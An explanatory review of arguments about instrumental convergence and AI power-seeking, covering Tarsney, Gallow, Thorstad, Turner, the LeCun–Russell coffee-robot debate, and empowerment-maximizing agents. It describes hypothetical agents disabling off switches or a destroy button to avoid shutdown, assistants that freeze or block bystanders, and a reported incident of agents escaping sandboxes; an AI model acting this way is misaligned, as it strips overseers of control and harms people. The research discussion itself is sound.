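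Many choices can't be ranked in any of these ways, and Tarsney proves that no ranking could cover every choice and still predict what agents with random goals will do. In a version of his example with four outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and gives the other three equal chances. A second position lets it raise any one outcome's chance to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that finds only one outcome bad prefers the first position, which guarantees it a good result, while the second gives it a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that finds only one outcome good prefers the second position, which gives that outcome a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3.

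Some knowledge of how values are distributed can settle such cases. If the four values are independent and uniformly distributed, half of all agents choose each position. If they are exponentially distributed, three quarters choose to raise the chance of their favourite. But this requires evidence about agents' goals, which the argument was supposed to do without.

In his own reply, Tarsney considers absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery over outcomes, so no expected utility maximizer could prefer another position, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. He concludes that instrumental convergence predicts the most about agents with a real chance of gaining that much control. It may predict very little in a world of many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and uses up a lot of resources.

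### Gallow's objection

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that anything troubling follows from arbitrary desires. As Thorstad reports the argument, very few goals remain convergent under reasonable constraints on what we may assume about an agent's desires. Gallow accepts that agents may tend to preserve options, but argues that disempowering humanity could reduce an agent's options because it would have fewer others to interact with. A tendency to keep options open is also weaker than a tendency to make them as secure as possible. Showing that agents will seek power in a problematic sense therefore requires further assumptions about what they want.

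Gallow also warns against making the claim true by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, then power is trivially useful, whatever the ends are. Tarsney admits that his simplest results are elementary, but replies that they have consequences for choices in which gaining power has drawbacks. They imply that an agent that would benefit from a more powerful position should accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get there.

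The best reply to the point about lost company is that an agent with absolute power could still leave people alone, or trade or talk with them if this served its goal. This reply is weaker for an agent that wants to deal with free and independent people, since they might not remain so after a takeover. Gallow's more general point still holds, because even Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be random or close to random.

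### Useful, pursued, or pursued to the point of catastrophe

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its own.

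Only the third claim supports the prediction of an existential catastrophe, and Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish it. An agent can put itself in a better position to achieve its goals and still want to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Most people, for example, pursue money to some extent, but very few try to rule the world.

Tarsney's point about near-absolute power is the best reply here, but its force depends on how well the agent expects to do without such power. Suppose a bid for absolute power brings an agent either its best outcome, worth 1, or its worst, worth 0. An agent that can expect 0.99 by leaving people in charge should make the bid only if its chance of success is above 99%, while an agent that can expect only 0.2 should make it at any chance above 20%. The gap between the second claim and the third therefore narrows for capable agents with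 little to lose. It stays wide for agents that are nearly satisfied already or that count the takeover itself as a serious harm.

Gaining power does not always take it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, as might happen between people and an AI system resisting shutdown.

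Thorstad also challenges the counting argument by replacing the shutdown state in the two-room world with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has a thousand states with independent uniform rewards, it contains the best place to end up for more than 99% of goals. By the logic of the theorem, most agents would go there and stay, so designers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that sounds absurd because no sensible agent would care which sheep it was counting, then the number of states isn't a good guide to what agents want, and the fact that shutdown is a single state doesn't show that agents will avoid it.

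Defenders can answer that the count should cover only differences that an agent's goal could plausibly depend on. For the tasks people give AI systems, it matters whether a bridge is finished, but not whether a sheep is number 12 or number 13. Turner and Tadepalli's example with the key and the sword restricts the count in this way, since it exchanges the values of items and ignores all other differences between screens. This is a good answer to Dreamland, but it makes the theorem less general, because somebody has to decide which differences matter, and that requires knowledge of the tasks and the training.

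Thorstad's last objection is that rearranging an agent's values doesn't tell us how the agent will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have ended up with those values. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime without making him more likely to commit a crime. A superintelligent agent with reasonable training could likewise learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, however many rearrangements of its values favour disempowerment.

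Turner and Tadepalli would reply that AI developers, unlike parents, do rearrange values. They set different rewards for different tasks, and they can redirect a system that is useful for many tasks. Across many systems and tasks, some settings may then favour power even if most developers are careful. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. But developers' ability to redirect systems doesn't make every rearrangement equally likely. They redirect a system from one useful task to another, and they have no reason to swap the value of helping someone with the value of robbing them.

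To support his optimism, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can recognize the problem with a badly specified goal, but a reply to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an agent would do when its actions have real effects.

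### Turner's later view

Turner has since criticized his own theorem. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post that presents the theory. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are the standard models of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.) In the note, he calls the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment".

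He complains that the post gives a badly unrealistic picture of what rewards do. The theorem treats the reward function as the agent's goal. In actual training, rewards are signals that adjust a neural network, and the resulting network need not try to maximize reward. It could have learned some other goal, a habit that worked during training, or even a drive for power itself. Counting reward functions is therefore not the same as counting the goals that trained systems will have.

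Turner thinks the 2022 paper's treatment of rewards is more realistic because he and Tadepalli model them as settings of a training process and study how the trained behaviour changes with them. But their argument still needs a link between reward settings and learned goals. They expect different rewards to instil different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities, though they call this speculation.

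The calculation for the fork still holds despite the note. An agent that plans toward a goal has reason to take the branch that contains its best outcome, wherever the goal came from. If goals vary widely enough, larger branches contain that outcome more often. Neither theorem shows that training produces such agents, or that their goals vary that much.

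## The view that reliable steering alone does not lead to power-seeking

A ball placed anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom, and if somebody pushes it, it rolls back. Even after a million pushes, it can do no more than it could at the start. This is reliable steering in Flint's sense, but the ball makes no plans, so the theorems about agents with random goals don't apply to it.

The human body steers its own temperature in a similar way, sweating in the heat and shivering in the cold to stay close to 37°C. This self-regulation, called homeostasis, can continue for a lifetime without giving the body any new abilities. Like the thermostat, the body shows that a system can keep returning to its target without expanding. Anyone who expects a particular system to expand therefore has to point to something in it that these systems lack.

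Making a system more robust does not necessarily change this. *The ground of optimization* compares a ball in a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. If somebody builds a barrier across the slope, the ball stops there when it is alone, but the robot can lift it over. The robot makes the system much more robust, but the target is still just a ball at the bottom of a valley.

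A system can also be robust to some disturbances and not to others. Flint's self-driving car can recover from being moved to another part of the road, but not from a change to critical code in its memory. A thermostat compensates for an open window but does nothing to stop a person from unplugging it. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* gives the example of a chess program, which plays to win but doesn't resist being switched off just before checkmate. Skilled steering therefore doesn't automatically lead to self-preservation. But a chess program has no information about its power supply and no move that could protect it, so the example is weak evidence about an agent that has both.

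### The coffee robot

LeCun and Zador suggest in Scientific American that machines lack the evolutionary history that led humans to seek dominance. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors dominate one another, so people tend to assume that the two go together. Among Asian elephants, however, females live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Both sexes are intelligent, so intelligence alone can't explain the fighting.

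*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the Facebook discussion that followed when LeCun posted the article in 2019. In it, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a small world in which a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee. A person there switches the robot off with probability *p*, unless the robot first presses a button that switches off the person. The robot gets the coffee with probability 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone, and with certainty if it presses it. An agent that maximizes reward therefore presses the button, however small *p* is, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct or a desire for power.

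Zador doubts that pressing the button would be the best plan in practice, because people might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. If the threat of retaliation lowers the robot's chance of getting the coffee by two percentage points, the robot should press the button only if *p* is above 2%.

Russell answers that pressing is optimal in the world he defined. He is right, and one such world refutes the claim that power-seeking always requires a built-in drive for power. But one example doesn't show how often real agents will face similar choices. Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, complains that nobody in the discussion realized they should have been debating how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that agents learn to do it.

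LeCun first replies to Russell that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has any reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off. This works for errands, but it grants that the robot has a reason to preserve itself until the delivery, and it doesn't cover tasks that never end. A robot that has to keep a pot of coffee warm has reason to stay switched on indefinitely, even if it has no use for a second pot. So a task like the thermostat's may give a planning agent a reason to resist shutdown without giving it a reason to expand.

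Most of LeCun's other replies are about prevention. He says designers could include safeguards in the objective, change the objective when problems appear, or build a second, specialized machine to stop the first. He compares leaving out safeguards to building cars without brakes. Russell points out that Facebook had maximized clicks before deciding that this was the wrong objective, but LeCun sees this as an ordinary mistake that people noticed and corrected. These replies may be good reasons not to expect a catastrophe, but they don't show that steering is harmless by itself, because they assume that a machine could cause harm if nothing were done to prevent it.

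LeCun also argues that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired objectives. Otherwise, he asks, why don't orangutans try to dominate each other? But orangutans live mostly alone, so dominating others may do little to help them achieve other goals.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the exchange, suggested that the two sides might differ partly in how much certainty they demand. LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem of misaligned goals, while Russell thought this was not enough when the risk was existential.

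In 2019, LeCun could also say that essentially no AI system was autonomous. That is no longer true, and the systems he now favours would plan their own actions. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes a program with a model of the world. People specify a target state, and the program searches for a series of actions that leads there. Like Russell's robot, such a program has no drive for dominance, but it might still disable an off switch, depending on which actions the search considers and what rules them out. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun proposes building guardrails into such systems, which he thinks would make them safe by construction.

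In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun blames this and similar incidents on "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments that were supposed to contain the agents. He says the agents are "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini, 2026). Bengio disagrees, and writes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents coordinated toward goals nobody had specified. If LeCun is right about the cause, the incidents support Russell's argument, because the agents gained access to more of the world while carrying out an assigned task, without any special drive to do so.

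### Twelve disturbances and twelve responses

W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), worked out how many responses a regulator needs to stay on target, a result known as the law of requisite variety.

Imagine a clock with a single hand that should always point to 12. A disturbance pushes the hand forward by a whole number of hours, from 0 to 11. A regulator sees where the hand has ended up and turns it forward to bring it back to 12. To succeed every time, the regulator needs twelve different responses. It has to turn the hand 11 hours after a push of one hour, 10 hours after a push of two, and so on, and leave the hand alone if it hasn't moved.

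Ashby's proof has three steps:

1. Assume that if the regulator always gave the same response, different disturbances would lead to different outcomes. This is true of the clock.
2. Each response can then produce the acceptable outcome for at most one disturbance.
3. With twelve disturbances and one acceptable outcome, the regulator therefore needs at least twelve responses.

A regulator with fewer responses than there are disturbances has to accept more than one outcome. The number of outcomes can't be lower than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, so with twelve disturbances and only four responses, the hand will end up in at least three different positions. In bits, the law is V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R), where V is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities, and E, D and R are the outcomes, disturbances and responses. Twelve disturbances have a variety of about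 3.58 bits, so the responses need at least that much variety to reduce the variety of outcomes to zero.

A system can also absorb some disturbances passively, as thick walls do for a heated house. *The Law of Requisite Variety* includes this buffering as a constant K, which gives V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K. Suppose a stiff joint in the clock reduces the twelve pushes to six distinct effects, with two pushes producing each effect. K is then 1 bit, and six responses are enough.

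A regulator that has the twelve responses it needs to keep a clock on 12 gains nothing from a thirteenth. Turning the hand by 12 hours, for example, has the same result as not turning it. An option-keeping objective, by contrast, can reward control that the regulator doesn't need. If the regulator could also set a second clock and sense its position, its empowerment would double from 3.58 to 7.17 bits, but it would be no better at keeping the first clock on 12.

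A regulator also uses its options for the opposite purpose from an agent that maximizes variety, because it varies its actions to keep the outcome constant. When it succeeds every time, the hand ends in the same position whatever the pushes were, so the mutual information between the pushes and the final position is zero.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objects that the law is a limited tautology and not generally applicable, and that relying on it may lead designers to miss other ways of controlling a system. The ball in the bowl is a good example of the law's limits, because gravity and friction return it to the same place from infinitely many positions without it choosing any response. Ashby's first assumption doesn't hold there, so his minimum doesn't apply.

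But even where the assumption fails, a regulator may need fewer than twelve responses and never needs more, since one suitable response for each disturbance is enough. The objection is therefore no reason to think that robustness requires ever more options.

### New disturbances and endless backups

The best counterargument is that nobody can list all the disturbances in advance. The clock regulator may run out of electricity, its parts may wear out, or somebody may want the clock to show a different time. New kinds of disturbance keep arising, and each may require a new response. Even familiar disturbances leave some chance of failure, so no target is completely secure.

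Suppose a controller has to keep the lights on in a hospital ward during a power cut. It can install backup generators, each of which fails to start 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all *n* generators fail with probability 0.1ⁿ, so the system's reliability is 1 − 0.1ⁿ. The last column of the table gives the controller's score if keeping the lights on is worth 1 and each generator subtracts 0.005.

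| Generators | Reliability | Gain from the last generator | Score after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.980 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.984 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.9799 |
| 5 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 | 0.97499 |

What the controller does depends on its objective:

- If it has to be 99% reliable, it stops at two generators.
- If it maximizes reliability and generators are free, it never stops, because every additional generator helps a little.
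- If it maximizes reliability minus the cost of 0.005 per generator, it stops at three, because the fourth would add only 0.0009.

Even if a generator cost only a millionth of the value of keeping the lights on, the controller would stop at six generators. An agent that maximizes robustness may therefore need few resources, as long as its backups fail independently and it counts their costs.

However, a fixed standard of reliability doesn't always keep an agent's needs small. One reason is that the risk of failure adds up over time. If there is one power cut a year, and someone repairs the generators after each, a ward with two generators has only about a 37% chance of getting through a century without a blackout. It needs four generators to have a 99% chance, and six to have the same chance over ten thousand years. No fixed number is enough for all time, so a controller that had to be 99%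 sure of never having a blackout would have to keep adding generators forever, though more and more slowly.

This matters most if a single failure is permanent. A thermostat can let the room cool for an hour and then warm it up again, so it can recover from many failures. But Flint notes that every basin of attraction has an edge, beyond which the system no longer returns. If disturbances have no upper limit, one will eventually push the system over that edge, just as a hard enough push will knock a ball out of a bowl.

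The other reason is that backups can share a weakness. Suppose floods cause 2% of power cuts and disable all the generators at once. Adding more generators then can't make the ward more than 98% reliable. To reach 99%, the controller would have to do something else, such as move the generators to the roof or control the river.

This is a better argument for expansion than the one about endlessly adding generators, because it explains why an agent might seek new kinds of influence and not just more of the same equipment. A person who can switch the whole system off is also a shared weakness. If the required reliability is high enough, an agent might have to prevent that person from doing so.

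### Being robust and maximizing robustness

A system can be robust without maximizing robustness. A ball in a bowl is robust, but it does nothing to make the bowl deeper or wider. A system that maximizes robustness compares situations by how likely they are to keep it on target, and always prefers the more secure one. The definition of reliable steering doesn't include this further objective. Holders of the view can therefore accept everything about the generators and still attribute the expansion to the objective rather than the steering.

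Critics can reply that this objective is extremely common. If an agent earns a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and 0 otherwise, it maximizes its expected reward by maximizing the probability that it gets the coffee. Russell's robot therefore maximizes robustness, although its designer gave it only an ordinary task. Even when the goal is as limited as one cup of coffee, an agent can always try to make success a little more certain.

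The Human Progress essay supports the view and argues that self-preservation is not an inevitable result of intelligence. It accepts, however, that gathering resources can be rational for a system that must be absolutely sure of fetching the coffee, because resources provide resilience and control. The essay proposes giving AI systems goals that apply only while the systems are running and always remain subject to further instructions. If designers could do this reliably, it would remove the systems' reason to resist shutdown. But the essay only recommends such goals and doesn't show that training will produce them.

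The downsides of acquiring more resources don't necessarily prevent power-seeking either, because an agent takes into account only those that its objective includes. Suppose the hospital controller can take another generator from the hospital next door. If its objective ignores that hospital, the harm done there won't deter it, however great. A penalty on the number of generators would limit the hoarding, but the controller might then try to become more secure in some other way that its objective doesn't penalize.

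*Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of power. Goal-robust power is being in a position to achieve your goals in the long run under varying circumstances. A traveller with money for a taxi has more of it than one without, because they can still get to the airport if the bus breaks down. Resource-control power is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's labour. Levinstein and Rushing expect AI systems with goals to seek goal-robust power, but think this need not lead them to seek resource-control power.

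How much an agent that steers reliably will seek power depends on its goal and its other abilities. A great mathematician who wants to prove theorems needs to stay alive and have somewhere to live. She would cross the street for ten million dollars, but she might not spend years getting rich, since that would take time away from mathematics. A car helps someone get to work on time only if they can drive. Levinstein and Rushing therefore remain uncertain whether advanced AI would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence, and estimate the probability at 25%.

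One of their examples is more worrying. They imagine an AI that calculates the digits of π and wants to be robust to disasters and hostile rivals. It might fill the galaxy with hardy microorganisms that do the calculation, rather than seize chip factories. Such an agent might not want the resources people usually worry about, but it would still be expanding on a huge scale. An agent's plans may look less like the thermostat's as it tries to survive more kinds of disaster.

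### A switch that turns the lights off

Maximizing robustness is not an option-keeping objective, because it does not reward open options in themselves. The hospital controller is scored on whether the lights stay on, so having more options raises its score only if they help keep the lights on.

The two objectives lead to different choices when an option threatens the target. Suppose an engineer offers the controller a switch that turns off the lights in the ward. A controller that maximizes its empowerment over the lights would accept the switch if it had no other way to turn them off, because it could then bring about two results instead of one. A controller that maximizes the reliability of the lights would refuse the switch, because a fault or an intruder could trip it. If the switch were already there, this second controller would have reason to remove it.

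Average-goal power averages over many goals, so it would also favour the switch if those goals included a dark ward as well as a lit one. Maximizing robustness keeps the goal fixed and averages over many possible disturbances. Levinstein and Rushing draw this distinction between goal-robust and goal-agnostic power. An agent has goal-agnostic power if an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal would consider the agent likely to achieve it.

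Reliable steering and option-keeping objectives can still lead to similar behaviour. If a controller can't predict what will go wrong next, almost any tool, store of fuel or source of information might prove useful. It may then collect nearly as many options as an agent that values them for their own sake. But its power-seeking would still be instrumental, and it would give up any option that made it less reliable at reaching its target.

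### Options as the target

A system can also reliably steer toward having many options. For example, Jung and colleagues' empowerment-maximizing pendulum steered toward the upright position. This target set is small, but the pendulum can reach many different futures from it.

A designer could also set a limited number of options as the target. A controller that has to keep two working generators in reserve would replace one that broke and otherwise leave things as they were. A controller designed to have as many generators as possible would keep acquiring more, even if it steered no more reliably than the first.

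## What option-maximizing agents do to their surroundings and to people

Few option-keeping objectives include a term for equipment such as generators. They score the futures available to the agent, so they give it a reason to change its surroundings only when doing so opens up more futures. The most direct effect concerns survival. In a footnote to their 2005 paper, Klyubin and colleagues consider an agent that a predator might eat. Once the agent is dead, all its actions have the same effect, so its empowerment drops to zero. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid death, even though its designers gave it no explicit reward for surviving or penalty for dying.

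### What a shutdown costs

The same reasoning applies to an off switch. On the open grid, an agent with a horizon of five steps can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. If somebody pauses it for the first two steps, it can reach only 25 cells in the remaining three, and its empowerment falls to about 4.64 bits. If somebody shuts it down permanently, its empowerment is zero.

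An occupancy-maximizing agent scores nothing after a permanent shutdown, just as it scores nothing after death. While running, it chooses evenly among the grid's five actions and scores log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, per step. With γ at 0.9 and β at 0, its discounted future score totals about 23.2 bits. The table compares the scores in bits at the moment an interruption begins.

| | Empowerment, 5 steps ahead | Empowerment, 100 steps ahead | Maximum occupancy |
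|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 5.93 | 14.30 | 23.2 |
| Two-step pause | 4.64 | 14.24 | 18.8 |
| Ten-step pause | 0 | 14.00 | 8.1 |
| Permanent shutdown | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For an agent that looks five steps ahead, a ten-step pause is as bad as a permanent shutdown, because the pause ends beyond its horizon. An agent that looks 100 steps ahead loses very little from the same pause. A longer horizon can therefore make an agent more tolerant of short interruptions, but a permanent shutdown still removes all its options.

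These scores matter only if the agent can affect what happens. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody will shut the agent down before its next five steps, and the final sensor reading shows whether this has happened. Its empowerment is 99% of 5.93 bits, or about 5.87, by the same calculation as for the switch that visibly jams. Disabling the off switch would restore the missing 0.06 bits. No other action on the open grid improves the score, so the agent would disable the switch, however small the risk. If a pushable box were nearby, the agent might go to it first, since that could add up to 1.86 bits. If a shutdown were certain whatever the agent did, every action would score zero and it would have no reason to resist.

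An option-keeping objective can make an agent resist shutdown without the kind of survival instinct that LeCun and Zador say machines lack. This follows from the definitions, assuming the agent's model of the world includes the off switch and a way to disable it.

### Stairs, bridges and dams

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) put option-maximizing agents in a small three-dimensional world of earth blocks, similar to Minecraft. An agent could move and could pick up, place or destroy blocks, carrying only one at a time. It scored each possible action by trying out 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions in an exact model of the world and counting the different places where it ended up. It then took the action with the highest count.

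In the first experiment, the agents had 1,000 turns and differed only in their bodies. The agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and used the earth to build staircases to the upper levels. The one that could fly treated blocks as obstacles and destroyed them. The one that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was, because it couldn't have got out of a hole. Its options still included the places it could reach by digging, although it never went there.

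Each agent rebuilt the world to suit its own body. Salge and colleagues calculated that the flying agent and the climbing agent would each have less empowerment in the other's finished world than in its own. Each agent was alone in its world, so the changes harmed no one. But the result shows how an agent might harm others without competing with them, because their options don't count in its score.

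In the next experiment, a stream of lava cut the agent off from the larger part of the world and killed any agent that stood beside it. The agent usually picked up a block, placed it over the stream and crossed. It compared only the states one action away, so it had not planned the bridge. Picking up the block increased the number of places it could reach within 15 steps, and so did placing it.

In the last experiment, lava advanced across the surface every five turns. The agents did little about the lava until it began to restrict their movement. Some then stood on a small island of blocks, some sealed themselves in a cave and dug tunnels, and some stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. None died in about 50 trials.

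The agents preserved themselves and reshaped their surroundings to move about more freely, but they did not hoard. They could carry only one block, and piling up earth would have raised their score only if it let them reach more places. Salge and colleagues suggest that an agent whose sensor also detected nearby blocks might build a greater variety of structures. Whether an option-maximizing agent gathers resources may therefore depend on whether its score includes them.

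In 2013, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv tested an extended form of empowerment in a game inspired by Pac-Man, in which predators hunt the player. The player did quite well without an explicit goal, as one would expect from the 2005 footnote. This too is evidence of self-preservation and local mobility, not of a drive to collect things or control anyone.

### When agents get in each other's way

Other agents can add to an agent's options or reduce them. Salge and colleagues mention an earlier study in which agents that could sense how many others were nearby formed clusters, because their sensor readings could vary only when others were around. In another study, unpredictable agents added noise that lowered the empowerment of an agent interacting with them. An empowerment-maximizing machine might therefore seek people out or avoid them, depending on its sensors and on how well it can predict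 their behavior.

Shah and colleagues studied two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent could turn only its own pendulum and was scored on its control over that pendulum's angle. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing its pendulum upright and hold it there, while the tendon restrained the weaker one. When the agents were about equally strong, both pendulums could stand upright together. But each agent then generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent whose pendulum stood upright alone, so a strong agent had no incentive to share.

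This is the clearest case of control over another agent in these experiments. But the tendon may explain it more than the objective does, since a controller designed only to hold one pendulum upright might restrain its neighbour in the same way. The stronger agent's score also doesn't include the weaker agent's loss, as either a penalty or a reward.

The second part of the study used a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. Without an objective, they soon all moved the same way, and each lost much of its control over its own direction. When each agent maximized its empowerment over its heading, the flock split into two streams that moved in opposite directions. The agents kept their freedom to turn, and none gained control of the others.

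In these experiments, one agent restricted another only with the pendulums, and no agent accumulated resources. This is weak evidence that option-maximizing agents are harmless, because the agents had nothing like money to accumulate and nobody tried to switch them off.

Shah and colleagues also had some agents maximize another agent's empowerment instead of their own. When the right-hand pendulum maximized the left-hand one's empowerment, the left-hand one could stand upright even when it was too weak to do so alone. In a flock of 100 agents, 99 maximized the empowerment of a single leader. They lined up with one another while the leader moved in the opposite direction, so the leader gained freedom and its helpers gave up theirs.

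### Maximizing somebody else's options

Jacob Cannell argues that brains seek power because reproduction is too far away to plan for, and he proposes building AI that also uses power as a stand-in for long-term goals. A selfish AI would predict possible futures, estimate its own empowerment in each and steer toward the one where it was highest. An altruistic AI would do the same with people's empowerment. It would not need a detailed model of human values, because power helps with nearly any long-term goal. It would also leave people free to change their goals, whereas an AI that had learned today's values might lock them in.

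The objection is that power is useful because people can use it to get what they want, even when that leaves them with fewer options. Suppose Ann has saved enough money for any one of 64 holidays. Her empowerment over holidays is 6 bits until she books one, and then it is zero. An assistant that maximized this quantity would try to keep her from ever booking. It might try to talk her out of each trip, or persuade her that she would rather have the money in the bank.

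Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques encountered a version of this problem in 2022. Their assistant tried to increase the number of states that another agent, the leader, could reach, without knowing what the leader wanted. It opened a door for the leader, and when it looked far enough ahead, it moved aside to let the leader go down a tunnel to a large reward. When it looked less far ahead, it blocked the way, because the leader had few options inside the tunnel.

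Cannell answers that power and goals conflict only in the short term, where an AI could use learned human values. In the long run, he says, the path that preserves the most power is also the best path for almost any goal. He adds that an AI that really empowered people would also give them power over itself.

The reply works for the tunnel, and for Ann if a holiday leaves her healthier and able to earn more. It doesn't work for goals that permanently use up options, such as the critics' example of someone who wants to die. Cannell responds that people usually try to prevent one another from wanting this, but others point out that several countries allow euthanasia. A less extreme example is spending the last of one's savings on a grandchild. The proposal to add learned values implies that empowerment can't settle such cases by itself.

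Maximizing effective empowerment, the information that a person's behaviour actually sends, would give the assistant no reason to make Ann hoard options she never uses, because those options add nothing to the measure. But it would cause a different problem by rewarding variety in what she does. If she took the same walk every morning without fail, her choice of walk would send no information, however much she enjoyed it.

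### Counting goals that people could reach

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham avoid some of these problems by counting goals instead of bits of influence. They described an objective of this kind in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and derived a revised version from axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). The robot doesn't try to find out what anyone wants. It considers a wide range of possible goals and works upward from them:

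1. For each goal *g*, estimate the chance C(g) that a person would reach it if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. The estimate allows for human mistakes, habits and social norms.
2. Combine the goals into that person's individual power, I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more than unreliable ones.
3. Combine the people into P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where the sum runs over everyone and ξ sets how strongly the objective protects those with the least power.
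4. Combine P over time and across uncertain futures, and favour actions that lead to higher values without always taking the best one. This leaves some protection if the measure has missed something important.

If ζ is 2, a person who is certain to reach whichever of two goals they choose has 1 bit of power. A person with four goals but only an even chance of reaching the one they choose has 0 bits, since 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0.

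The third step makes it very hard to justify taking away a person's last choice. If ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each, P is 0. If the robot takes one person's bit away, P becomes negative even if the other person gains a million bits. If the objective were the sum of everyone's bits, this trade would increase it.

This objective also handles the problem with Ann's holiday better. Her power includes the chance that she goes on the trip she chooses, given how the robot behaves, so a robot that always talked her out of travelling would reduce her power. A robot with this objective may still delay an irreversible choice to check it. Heitzig and Potham calculate that if people are patient and make a mistake 10% of the time, a robot whose objective counts only their immediate power should ask for one confirmation before it obeys. In their model, this raises the discounted chance that a person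 gets what they want from about 89% to 96%. An empowerment-maximizing robot would have no reason to ask, because empowerment doesn't account for mistakes.

For the same reason, such a robot would offer as many options as possible, while Heitzig and Potham's robot would stop adding options when more would make people choose badly. The best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably a person picks the option they want. If β is 3 and ζ is 2, their robot would offer about 19 options.

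Shutdown remains a problem. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can disable its own pause button and destroy button. For most settings, it leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. It also disables the pause button if it expects people to use the buttons too often, or if its help makes too large a difference to their power. The robot resists shutdown to preserve people's power, since its objective doesn't count its own options, but that may not reassure someone trying to shut it down. A robot that overestimated its own usefulness would also resist more than it should.

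Heitzig and Potham expect other side effects. A robot that did research might share all its findings with people and still gain more power than they did, because it alone understood some of the findings. It might also give people false beliefs about how others will behave if this helped them to coordinate. Heitzig and Potham consider it unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power by this measure, but that is a weak defence when the measure itself is in question.

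So far there has been one small test, in a grid world where a locked door separated a person from part of the grid. The robot counted every open cell as a possible goal. Heitzig and Potham trained it five times from different random starting points, and each time it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is encouraging, but the grid had only one person and no off switch, so the experiment didn't test how the robot handles conflicts between people or whether it would resist being shut down.

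### Help for one person at another's expense

An assistant that works for one user has no reason to protect anyone else's power. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured how such an assistant affects a bystander. They placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked to a goal and received a new one on arrival. The assistant learned to help only the user, either by maximizing the user's effective empowerment over three steps or by inferring the user's goal and helping them reach it.

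The bystander counted as disempowered if they had less effective empowerment over the whole run than they would have with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts for each type of assistant.

| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Serving the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
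| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In the worst layouts, the assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One stood on the bystander's goal and stayed there. Another arranged boxes into a narrow passage and blocked it with its own body. A third could have freed a bystander from a corner but never did, because the user's goals never appeared in that corner. The assistants that could freeze the bystander did so when the bystander moved near the user.

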